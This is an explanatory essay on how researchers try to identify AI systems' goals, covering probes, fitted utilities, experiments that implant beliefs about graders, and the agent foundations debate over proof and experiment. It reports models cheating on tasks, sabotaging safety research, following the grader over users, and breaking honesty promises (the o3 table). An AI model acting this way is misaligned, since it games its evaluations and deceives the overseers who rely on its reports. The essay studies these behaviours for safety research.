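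In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, human-like traits belong to a character that the network portrays. The network can portray many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why, when Anthropic trained its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude surprisingly also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. A person who cheats may well have other bad traits, so training that makes cheating more likely also makes a generally bad character more likely. On this account, we can attribute beliefs and desires to the Assistant without attributing them to the network.

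Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, doubts that the friendly character that talks to users controls what the system does. He compares it to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on Berlin's reassurances, probably sincerely, and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. His claim rests on his impressions from using two models, not on an experiment. If he is right, asking a model about its goals gives us evidence about the part that answers questions, but the part that writes code may behave differently.

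The relevant unit could also be smaller than a character. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions in particular contexts. One example is a robot's routine for grabbing any piece of rubbish near the centre of its view. Training strengthens some of these computations and weakens others. A system made of many such computations might have no single goal, although an observer could still fit one to its behaviour.

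Each of these descriptions might be useful for different predictions. But a test result applies only to what the researcher tested, usually one set of weights with particular prompts and tools.

### The training reward and the learned goal

Reinforcement learning scores a model's actions with a reward function, but Levine warns that the trained model's goal is often not to maximise that function, especially when the model is used in an environment unlike the one it was trained in. He cites experiments on goal misgeneralisation that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. In the best-known example, an agent received a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right.

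The training process faced the same ambiguity as an observer who watches an agent in only one environment. Let $R_{\text{coin}}$ reward the agent for reaching the coin and $R_{\text{end}}$ for reaching the end of the level. In the training levels, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J_{R_{\text{coin}}}(\pi) = J_{R_{\text{end}}}(\pi),$$

so no amount of practice on those levels could favour one goal over the other. Moving the coin in a few levels helps only a little. If the coin is elsewhere in 1% of them, an agent that always runs to the right still collects about 99% of the available reward.

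Levine also cites Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. A training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the weights, strengthening whatever computations led to high-scoring actions. These computations need not represent reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how training selects for ways of thinking, gives the extreme case of a model that memorises a table of good actions for every training environment. The reward hypothesis concerns whether we can write a goal as a reward function, so it does not imply that training on that function produces the goal.

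A policy's complexity may also affect whether training produces it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies an idealised learner that spreads probability over policies. It proves that the local learning coefficient, which measures a policy's complexity from the shape of the regret function around it, governs where this probability concentrates. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In a gridworld experiment, regret fell in sudden steps while the coefficient rose. Running to the right is presumably simpler than looking for a coin. If training finds the simpler policy first and it already earns full reward, there is no pressure to learn the more complex one.

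### Fitting utilities to stated choices

One way to look for a model's goal is to ask it to choose between outcomes. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this with language models in 2025 and fitted utility functions to the models' stated choices. This approach uses the economists' definition of a goal, in which consistent preferences determine a utility function.

Real choices vary from one occasion to the next, so a fit of this kind needs a model of the noise. With noisy rationality and $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

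$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

Suppose a language model chooses a malaria vaccine over a new bridge 73% of the time, and the bridge over a free concert 73% of the time. Under a logistic choice rule, each figure implies a difference in utility of about 1. The vaccine should therefore be worth about 2 more than the concert, and the model should choose it over the concert about 88% of the time. If it does, one utility scale fits all three choices. If it chooses the vaccine over the concert only 60% of the time, no utility function fits all three under this rule.

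Other researchers have found that such preferences can change when someone rewords the question. Averaging over different wordings makes the results look more consistent, but it can hide this sensitivity. For example, the model might choose the vaccine 90% of the time when the question lists the vaccine first, and 30% of the time when it lists the bridge first. The average is 60%, so the fitted utility function shows a mild preference for the vaccine, even though the order of the options affects the answer far more than the options themselves do.

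Counting each wording as a separate outcome might make the choices consistent again, but a utility function that depends on the order of two phrases would not describe a goal about vaccines or bridges.

A model's stated choices also don't show what it would do. If Yudkowsky is right about current systems, a model could give perfectly consistent answers about the importance of honesty and still cheat on a programming task. To test whether a model acts as it answers, researchers would have to give it tasks in which its actions appear, from the information it has, to really affect the outcomes it was asked about, and compare its actions with its answers.

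### Comparing achievement with ability

A model may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it can't. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) doesn't separate these explanations, since it measures only how well the goal predicts the behaviour. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a method intended to separate them. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method measures a model's abilities in controlled environments, calculates the best behaviour those abilities allow, and compares that with what the model does.

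Suppose a model must find the cheapest of ten flights, each on its own web page. In a separate test, the model reads a price correctly 98% of the time and compares prices without error. If it opened all ten pages, it would read every price correctly with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, so it should find the cheapest flight at least that often. If it opens only three pages chosen at random, it will succeed no more than about 30% of the time. Most of the shortfall from 100% then comes from the model not using abilities it has.

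The standard here resembles bounded optimality, because it is the best that a system with these limits could do. Rajcic and Søgaard think that this method could in theory deal with some of their objections to behavioural measures, such as the stone that craves cheese but can't move. The stone can do no better than stay where it is, so its failure to reach the cheese no longer counts against it, though this still gives us no reason to think that it wants the cheese.

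The method measures devotion to a goal that the researchers have set. If an assistant stops after three pages, the score doesn't show whether it was careless or was pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly. The method also depends on the model doing its best in the tests of ability. If it made as little effort in those tests as in the task itself, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and conclude that it was fully devoted to the task. A model might also have every separate skill but be unable to combine them, which would look like a lack of effort unless the researchers had tested its ability to combine them.

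### Looking for goals inside the network

Behavioural tests can't distinguish two systems that act alike for different reasons, so some researchers examine the system's neural network. When a network processes an input, it computes intermediate values called activations. Researchers can train a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict some property of the network from these values.

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera used this method in 2024 to detect goal-directedness. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, they trained some models with sparse feedback and others with dense feedback, then trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations which kind it had received. Sparse feedback rewards only a few events, such as winning a game, while dense feedback also scores the steps along the way. A model trained with sparse feedback has to find those steps itself, so Xu and Rivera treat sparsity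 as a sign of goal-directedness.

This method needs no utility function, because the training condition replaces the definition of a goal. Relying on the training condition is also its main weakness, since the two kinds of training may produce other differences, such as how confidently a model chooses, and a classifier could rely on those instead. The classifier also wouldn't reveal which goal a model has, because models that pursue opposite goals could both have learned from sparse feedback.

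Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks, and even different parts of one network, can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that recognises one mechanism may miss the others. They also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that learns to search for something yellow in a maze where only the cheese is yellow will reliably find cheese, even though nothing in its head represents cheese as such.

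To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because the classifiers did no better than guessing.

The experiment doesn't establish this much. Its inputs were raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks that do the same thing can therefore have very different weights, and a classifier that fails on the weights might succeed on the activations. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the result may reflect the kind of classifier they used. Sorting data points into two classes is also very different from pursuing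 a goal over time.

A study of mouse brains by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard cite, suggests that mice represent how far they have progressed through a task and do not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. If language models work similarly, a probe for the goal itself might find nothing even in a highly goal-directed model.

Anthropic has nevertheless reported relevant evidence from probes of its recent models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that it was aware of a grader, the automated process that scores its work, in about 5% of sampled episodes. Neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading in these episodes. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish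 environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not. Altering the model's internal representation of the grader also changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

The last result is stronger evidence than a successful probe. A probe can pick up information that the network contains but never uses, while an intervention on a representation shows whether that representation affects what the network does. Such an effect still doesn't identify a goal, because agents with different goals can use the same information. For example, an honest employee and a flatterer may both think about what the boss wants, and both would act differently if they stopped.

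### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does what its grader rewards. The two behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. They therefore define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. *Discovering Agents* uses a similar test, which changes how the environment works and checks whether a system adapts. Højmark and colleagues change only the model's beliefs, so they don't have to wait for it to learn from new rewards.

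To change models' beliefs, Højmark and colleagues trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides, that presented the false claim as true. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been simplest, but a capable model may then suspect a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer looked like evidence against reward-seeking when it was really evidence for it. The invented documents described what somebody preferred but never how AI models responded, because a model might have imitated the response.

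An early version of the experiment failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain style of programming. The model concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learns what graders reward might infer that users want it too. The final version therefore sets two authorities against each other. For example, Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If $r_1$ is the rate at which the first copy uses comprehensions and $r_2$ is the rate for the second, the measure is

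$$\Delta = \log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model's choices favor the grader. The logarithms make changes from different starting rates comparable. A rise from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the measure, as does a rise from 95% to 98%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

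They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Over 14 programming evaluations, the copies increasingly followed the grader over the other authorities as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership. This suggests that the trend was not just a result of later copies being more influenced by documents of any kind.

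Another experiment made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task:

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone. Both sets of documents made the early copy break its promise less often than before, perhaps because all the documents mentioned honesty frequently.

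The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. So the measure was also higher after training that we would expect to encourage reward-seeking, in models that Højmark and colleagues had not trained themselves.

A low score would be harder to interpret than a high one, because in some environments the models seldom recalled the implanted facts. A small difference could therefore mean that a model didn't think of the grader's preference, not that it didn't care about it. The results also apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tested, nearly all programming. A model might consider graders when writing code but ignore them in conversation. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for length and tone, but they can't rule out that some other feature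 of the documents favoured one authority.

The measure also doesn't distinguish wanting the grader's approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means, such as to avoid further training that would change the model's other goals. Both motives lead to the same choices while a grader is watching. *Discovering Agents* suggests a possible way to tell them apart by cutting a variable off from everything it affects. Researchers could train a model on documents in which the grader's scores no longer affect it. The model should then stop following the grader's preferences if it sought approval only as a means, and continue if it sought approval for its own sake.

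This problem is harder to fix than the one in the coin game, where designers could move the coin in enough levels. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader gets a high reward in every training environment. Adding environments therefore does not select for a model that does what its developers intended.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

The trend in o3 raises the question of what makes training favour one way of reasoning over another. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Its core resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. If $p$ is the probability of reasoning about reward, and $a$ and $b$ are the average rewards with and without such reasoning, that equation gives

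$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b.$$

Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it brings higher rewards. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the tasks without such reasoning, which closes the gap in reward.

For example, suppose the gap starts at 0.5 and shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.2. The log-odds then rise by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ in total, which takes $p$ from 1% to about 11%. Now suppose the model trains in many environments, and the habit of thinking about reward carries over between them, so that it spreads twice as fast. If the ordinary skills are specific to each environment, the gap closes no faster than before. The log-odds then rise by 5, and $p$ reaches about 60%. Reward-seeking therefore prevails because the training is varied, although its advantage in each environment is the same.

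In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could start from a lower probability and still come to dominate if there were enough different environments. This result depends on assumptions the essay calls unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without thinking about reward never helps with reward-seeking attempts. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training might equally favour general skills that raise no concern. The same reader wanted the model to include a penalty for learning each skill.

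Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

The framework concerns how often a trait occurs, so researchers must first define the trait and be able to recognise it. They can't use it to find a goal that nobody has thought to look for. The definition also affects which models count as reward-seekers. *Physics of RL* defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. Højmark and colleagues instead ask whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. A model that acts on such beliefs without writing them down would meet the second definition,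 but a researcher who read only its reasoning would not count it under the first.

The o3 results fit the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking, but they don't test it, because they come from a single training run. Researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some in a few environments and others in many, and then applying the contrastive method to each copy. The essay suggests starting with simple models, in which researchers can set the initial advantage of reward-seeking and measure how far each skill carries over to new tasks.

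## Whether agency is studied by proof or by experiment

Researchers can test a claim about an AI system's goals by training copies of a model in different ways and comparing them. Some people in agent foundations, a field that seeks a mathematical theory of agents, mostly for AI safety, doubt that such experiments can answer their questions. Their critics think a theory that nobody tests on real agents may not describe any of them. The two sides have argued since at least 2018, mostly on the web forum LessWrong, and much of the argument is about which established science a theory of agents would resemble.

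### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact results about it, such as that two skaters who push off from each other keep the same total momentum. Biologists have no equation that gives an organism's fitness from simpler traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. For example, thick fur makes a fox fitter in the Arctic but less fit in a desert.

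Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the outlook that intelligence resembles momentum. People with this outlook find it natural that a simple theory could describe all intelligence, or that there is one ideal way to make decisions. Ngo was sceptical because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks is messy, and he thought his doubts about agent foundations had the same source.

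Several people replied that fitness has a useful mathematical theory too. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that biologists can define it as an organism's expected number of descendants and study it with standard models. Abram Demski mentioned the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Its best-known result, Hamilton's rule, is that a gene for helping spreads when

$$r b > c,$$

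where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number the relative gains, and $r$ measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings $r = 1/2$, so giving up one offspring pays if a sibling gains more than two. Evolutionary models usually assume things that are false of real animals, such as generations that never overlap. Demski expected theories of agency to be like this, mathematical and useful but built on simplifications.

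Kosoy compared a theory of intelligence with the abstract study of evolution, which describes what can evolve in general rather than each species. Similarly, a fairly simple physical theory can explain which shapes of continent are possible, though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. A particular brain may be as irregular as a coastline even if the theory of all possible minds is simple.

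Ngo answered that a theory this general might be true but of little use. For example, evolutionary theory might show that predators speed up evolution, but that would not help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy thought the example misleading, because AI developers build their systems from scratch, and offered cryptography as a better one. People used secret codes for centuries with almost no theory. Cryptographers can now show that breaking many different codes would require solving one of a few mathematical problems, which they have good reason to think are hard. Thoroughly examining whether these few problems are hard is easier than testing every code separately.

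Another participant objected that algorithms tend to become more complicated as they improve. Multiplying two 2-by-2 tables of numbers in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, but his method is harder to explain, and the fastest known methods for large tables are far more complicated. The best algorithm for intelligence might likewise be too complicated for anyone to understand. Kosoy replied that mathematicians could still hope to prove how fast multiplication can be, or to prove that ever faster methods need ever longer descriptions. We would learn a lot about multiplication from either result, even if the best algorithm was not simple.

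### Whether the theory would help in time

Rohin Shah agreed that people could learn more about ideal rationality. He only partly agreed that this would help build more understandable AI systems, and he doubted that it would happen soon enough to affect real systems.

Shah's main reason was that engineers build complicated things in layers, which works only if each layer is extremely reliable. A programmer who writes `x + y` doesn't think about the circuits that do the addition, because the result is almost always right. But if a rule holds 99% of the time, a design that relies on it a hundred separate times will work only about 37% of the time. He guessed that no theory of rationality would be precise enough to build on in this way. A less precise theory could still help with closely related questions, but it might be better to study those questions directly. For example, someone who wants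 to know how antidepressants work should test them on animals instead of working out a theory of the animals' fitness.

Demski shared Shah's doubts about timing but worked on the theory anyway, because he did not think anyone could make powerful AI systems safe with high confidence without understanding them better. He also thought an argument for safety did not need precise predictions if it relied on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. In computer security, for example, a system should not depend on an exact model of its attackers. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory could not justify much confidence in those assumptions.

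By 2020 Ngo thought that the real disagreement was about how much the limiting case of unlimited intelligence, such as AIXI, can tell us about the AI systems that people worry about. In a 2025 comment on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), he wrote that his position had changed dramatically and was now very close to realism, of which he had been a leading critic. He added that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. The comment gives no reasons for his change of mind.

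### Altair's case against experiments

In Altair's simplified account, scientists look for theories that explain what they have observed and predict what they have not, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair is trying to understand agents, which are real, but does so by reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair finds it odd when people ask which experiments agent foundations researchers plan to do.

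One reason offered for studying agency by proof is that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. A chess program makes the same moves whether a silicon chip runs it or a person works through it with pencil and paper. But this doesn't show that people can study agency without observing agents. Natural selection doesn't depend on a particular material either, since it can act on computer programs, yet Darwin relied on many observations of plants and animals. Altair also acknowledges that researchers do not yet know exactly which material-independent thing they are trying to define.

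Another reason is that Altair most wants to understand powerful agents, which did not exist in August 2025 and which Altair expects to be fatally dangerous by default. Altair thought existing AI models did not show the relevant behaviour, although experiments on them could answer other questions about AI safety.

Altair also thinks that people already have enough information about agents and lack only understanding. Everyone has spent decades among agents and has been one. Chemistry is different, because many theories of matter would fit everyday experience. In AI, researchers also already know the underlying rules, such as how a learning algorithm works. They want to know what will result from those rules, for example what fraction of AI systems would seek resources or power as a means to their other goals.

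### The precedent of computability

Altair's main precedent is computability theory, which studies what computers can do in principle. In 1936, without an electronic computer, Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that no such machine can solve certain problems. People also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Altair thinks Archimedes could not have discovered computability theory, because he lacked the experience that would have led him to the right concepts, but that people in Charles Babbage's time could have if they had urgently needed to.

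*Agent foundations* also states that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Readers doubted this, and one cited Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing. Turing was working on a question in pure mathematics, posed by David Hilbert, about whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement. His practical work on computers came later. Computability theory is still an example of a theory that people reached by thought and that applied to machines built afterwards, though they didn't develop it to prepare for those machines.

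Mathematicians also trusted Turing's definition of computation because it turned out to describe exactly the same set of problems as Alonzo Church's very different definition, which was based on functions and substitution. Definitions of agency disagree even about whether a falling stone or a chess program is an agent. If researchers with different starting points arrived at equivalent definitions of an agent, the comparison with Turing would be much stronger.

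The longest reply to Altair came from an anonymous commenter on LessWrong, who suspected that computation was an exception, since people have intuitive ideas about many things, including consciousness, but have formalised few of them as neatly. The commenter added that even computability theory must be checked against reality to show when its results matter. For instance, theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input size $n$. This definition includes an algorithm that takes $10^{30} n$ steps, which is useless in practice, and excludes one that takes $2^n$ steps, even though that one needs only about a million steps when $n = 20$.

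Mateusz Bagiński was persuaded that whiteboards and proofs might be enough to study agency, but he also considered that agency may be more like the subject matter of complex systems research. Researchers in that field can prove some things, but they often have to run simulations, and a surprising observation may give them something to explain. His example is Kleiber's law, the finding that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4, so that an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists had measured this long before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the way blood vessels and similar networks distribute resources. Bagiński thinks nobody can yet tell whether a theory of agents will resemble complex systems research or a field where proofs are enough.

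### Humans and current AI systems as tests

The anonymous commenter also disagreed that there is nothing to experiment on. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can run cheap tests on AI models. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy. People fit the model of an agent in some ways and not in others, and the commenter thought researchers would need new data to find out which.

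Altair replied that the post had meant experiments in a narrow sense, such as training neural networks, rather than all contact with reality. Altair constantly worries about whether assumptions are realistic and intends to test any theory that makes strong claims, but after more than three years did not yet have such a theory. Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory because neither makes predictions that anyone can check. Altair answered that the aim was a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This position is weaker than the original post's, because current systems must show at least part of what the theory describes if it is to make predictions about them.

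Cole Wyeth gave an example of such a prediction. Wyeth expected a language model to be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from AIXI's weighted mixture of programs, using examples in its prompt without extra training. An experiment appeared to confirm this. Wyeth calls the connection very loose, and it concerns prediction, which is only half of what AIXI does. But the prediction came from theoretical work and could have turned out false.

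Altair's premise about existing models has also become less accurate. Levine reports that the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, so it more than doubled between August 2025 and May 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal, and OpenAI's o3 increasingly followed its grader as training went on. These systems show much of what a theory of goals should explain. Superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, still does not exist. If Altair's "powerful agents" are superintelligent ones, researchers still cannot test them, but this exception is much narrower than it was in 2025.

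Researchers and commentators disagree about whether mathematical theories of agency should be tested on current AI systems. *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a 2026 essay, warns against building theories on top of other theories and compares the field to the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who wrote about desire in a notation resembling algebra. One commenter had already asked an audience in Tokyo why nobody was applying the mathematics to current language models. If the mathematics holds for every agent, researchers should be able to find out whether ChatGPT reasons like a logical inductor, or what rule Gemini uses to update its beliefs. Another commenter replied that most experiments on current systems examine what is easy to study, while the danger lies in future systems. Others disagreed, arguing that superintelligent systems will probably develop out of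 present ones and may resemble them, unless an AI system invents a completely different way to build AI.

Using experiments on weaker systems to predict how stronger ones will behave requires a theory. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes this point with a parable about a fraudulent investment scheme. Everyone who invested has received 144% of their money after two years, a return of 20% a year, and the scheme's spokesman says that anyone who trusts observation over theory must expect the same in future. But this expectation is also a theory, because it assumes that whatever produced the earlier payments will continue. Similarly, someone who infers from safe behaviour in today's models that stronger ones will be safe is assuming that the causes of that behaviour will stay the same. The parable is a good argument against relying on past results alone, but it does not show that a theory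 invented without any results is more reliable.

### Which successes people remember

The anonymous commenter thought that famous successes make pure theory look more promising than it is. People remember Einstein's confidence in general relativity but forget the many elegant theories that were wrong. The elegance of a theory of agents is therefore weak evidence that the theory is right, because infinitely many equally elegant theories do not describe the world.

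The LessWrong user aysja replied with a list of important concepts that people first reached largely by thought, including Galileo's ideas about motion, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory, Turing machines, Leo Szilard's work on Maxwell's demon, and Landauer's limit. The list also includes Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal", a stable structure without a regular repeating pattern. According to aysja, most experiments are forgotten too, and counting failures ignores how valuable the rare successes are.

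The commenter answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test and correct them. Experimenters usually find out when their ideas fail, but someone who only proves theorems may never learn that the theorems describe nothing. Some items on the list support this answer. Schrödinger started from measurements of the mutations caused by X-rays. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least $kT \log 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature, and physicists first tested the limit in 2012. But nobody could test it for the half century before that, so a lack of early experiments is not a reason to abandon a theory.

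In the 2018 discussion, one participant defended the search for simple theories by imagining two groups studying the planets, one that insists they move in circles and another that expects no simple rule at all. The first group is wrong, the participant argued, but the people who eventually find the right answer will be following its approach. Ngo replied that planets are unusually simple, and that a sociologist who wants to know what makes people happy would do better to collect evidence than to write down elegant equations. Even for the planets, Johannes Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's years of measurements to replace the circles with ellipses.

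### A self-contained theory or none

*Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of LessWrong posts by Fernand0 from June 2026, argues that either researchers will find a self-contained set of concepts and proofs about agency, as they did for computation, or there is no such subject. It rejects the compromise that the field just needs more empirical grounding. If agency is like computation, experiments are not part of its theory, just as building a computer is not part of computability theory. Fernand0 illustrates the other possibility with someone in the early 1800s who might have looked for one theory of blueness to explain lapis lazuli, the sky and the colour's meaning in German Romanticism. More experiments would not have rescued that theory, because there was no single thing to explain.

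This is a fair description of a finished theory, but researchers do not have one. They have many incompatible definitions and have to decide which to develop. Fernand0 accepts that empirical work could identify the parts worth pursuing but denies that it would belong to agent foundations, so the disagreement is partly about what to call this work. A reader objected that a theory meant to solve a problem must at least describe existing examples of the problem. Fernand0 replied that people might come to understand agents that are more powerful than today's but simpler in structure, just as chemists can make useful materials without being able to analyse every molecule.

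### Levine's invitation to mathematicians

Levine, writing for mathematicians in September 2026, sees a role for both proof and experiment. He wants definitions of goals and beliefs that researchers can use to measure a real system. He divides the development of an AI system into defining what it should do, measuring success, training, testing and deployment, and expects people to return to the earlier steps when they find failures at the end. In his example, a mathematician asks an AI tool to prove an inequality and gets a correct proof of a weaker statement than intended. The mistake is in the definition of the task, so checking the proof would not reveal it.

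He also describes networks that learn to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A network trained on this task represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a circle with $p$ numbers, the angles are

$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi a}{p}, \qquad \theta_a + \theta_b = \frac{2\pi (a+b)}{p},$$

and going all the way round changes nothing, so the result is always right. The correctness of the method is a theorem, but researchers found out that networks use it by examining trained ones. Networks also learn to multiply in other mathematical groups, with methods that vary from one training run to the next. Levine asks mathematicians for a theorem that predicts how often each method appears, and names the existing records of trained networks as the data it would have to explain.

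Another of his examples shows how an experiment can limit the use of a correct theorem. Statisticians had proved that a model with few adjustable numbers, compared with the amount of data, will usually do about as well on new data as on the data used to fit it. Researchers then trained large neural networks on data whose labels they had replaced with random ones, and the networks memorised all of them. People had hoped that counting adjustable numbers would explain why these same networks do well on new examples when the labels are real, but the experiment showed that it could not.

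A commenter in *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a LessWrong discussion from July 2026, thinks that making AI safe is more a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one. Levine accepts that deciding what AI ought to do is partly a question of philosophy, ethics and politics. But the commenter's point also applies to the concepts that mathematicians would need before they could start. Recruiting more people to prove theorems about goals will not help much if nobody has the right concept of a goal.

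### Choices or mental states

Economists have had a similar dispute about utility. As *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) explains, people can seldom measure utility objectively, so in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from what consumers buy. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory can predict well even if it does not describe what goes on in anyone's head. In a passage Evonomics quotes, he compares economic agents with expert billiard players, whose shots one can predict by assuming they know the formulas for the best angles. The players do not use the formulas, but they would not be experts unless they could somehow reach much the same results.

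Friedman's exact position is uncertain. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds Friedman's essay inconsistent and argues that it can be reread as a defence of theories that describe real causes. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics*, defend such theories directly. They define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs only redescribe behaviour, and mentalism as the view that these states are real, as electrons are, although nobody observes them directly. They favour mentalism because they think it fits the best scientific practice. They also reject the view that economists should replace beliefs and preferences with brain processes.

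The difference seems to matter when people want to predict the effects of a change. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a Tobin tax, a small tax on financial transactions. Suppose two investors have made the same trades, but one gains 0.1% from each trade and the other gains 2%. A tax of 0.5% would stop the first investor from trading but not the second. An economist can't predict this from their past trades alone and needs to know why each of them trades.

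A behaviourist can reply that the investors did behave differently, if behaviour includes what they would do under a tax. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* makes this argument against Dietrich and List. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. Wanting tea, for example, is whatever leads someone to choose tea, look for it when there is none, and so on. A hypothesis about such a state therefore seems to be just a hypothesis about how someone would respond to various inputs. The paper concludes that there is no sharp line between the two positions.

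The evidence relevant to an agent's goal depends on what a goal is. If a goal is only a summary of how a system would respond to every input, then a complete description of the system's policy includes everything there is to know about the goal, and theorems can establish which goals fit that policy. If a goal is a real internal state, two systems with the same policy, such as a planner and a lookup table, might differ in whether they have it. Researchers would then have to examine the system's internals, as Anthropic did when it altered Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader.

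### What would count against each side

A successful prediction would be the clearest evidence against the critics. Showell has asked for predictions about current or near-future systems, and Shah would have to reconsider if somebody produced a theory precise enough for engineers to build on. Wyeth's prediction is a start, but it is a single result about predicting data and falls far short of a theory of goals.

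Evidence against Altair's approach is harder to find, because Altair has no finished theory for an experiment to contradict. Altair expects to find out eventually whether the theory applies to reality, and in 2025 thought that developing it might take a few more years. Until then, the best evidence is indirect. If the main definitions of agency continue to conflict on simple cases like the thermostat, that would suggest agency, unlike computation, is not a single concept. By Fernand0's argument, the field would then have no subject of its own.

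A failed test does not refute a theorem, because the system tested may not meet the theorem's assumptions. The agents that Richens and colleagues tested, for example, did not meet them. But if capable AI systems repeatedly failed to meet the assumptions of such theorems, we would learn little about AI from the theorems.

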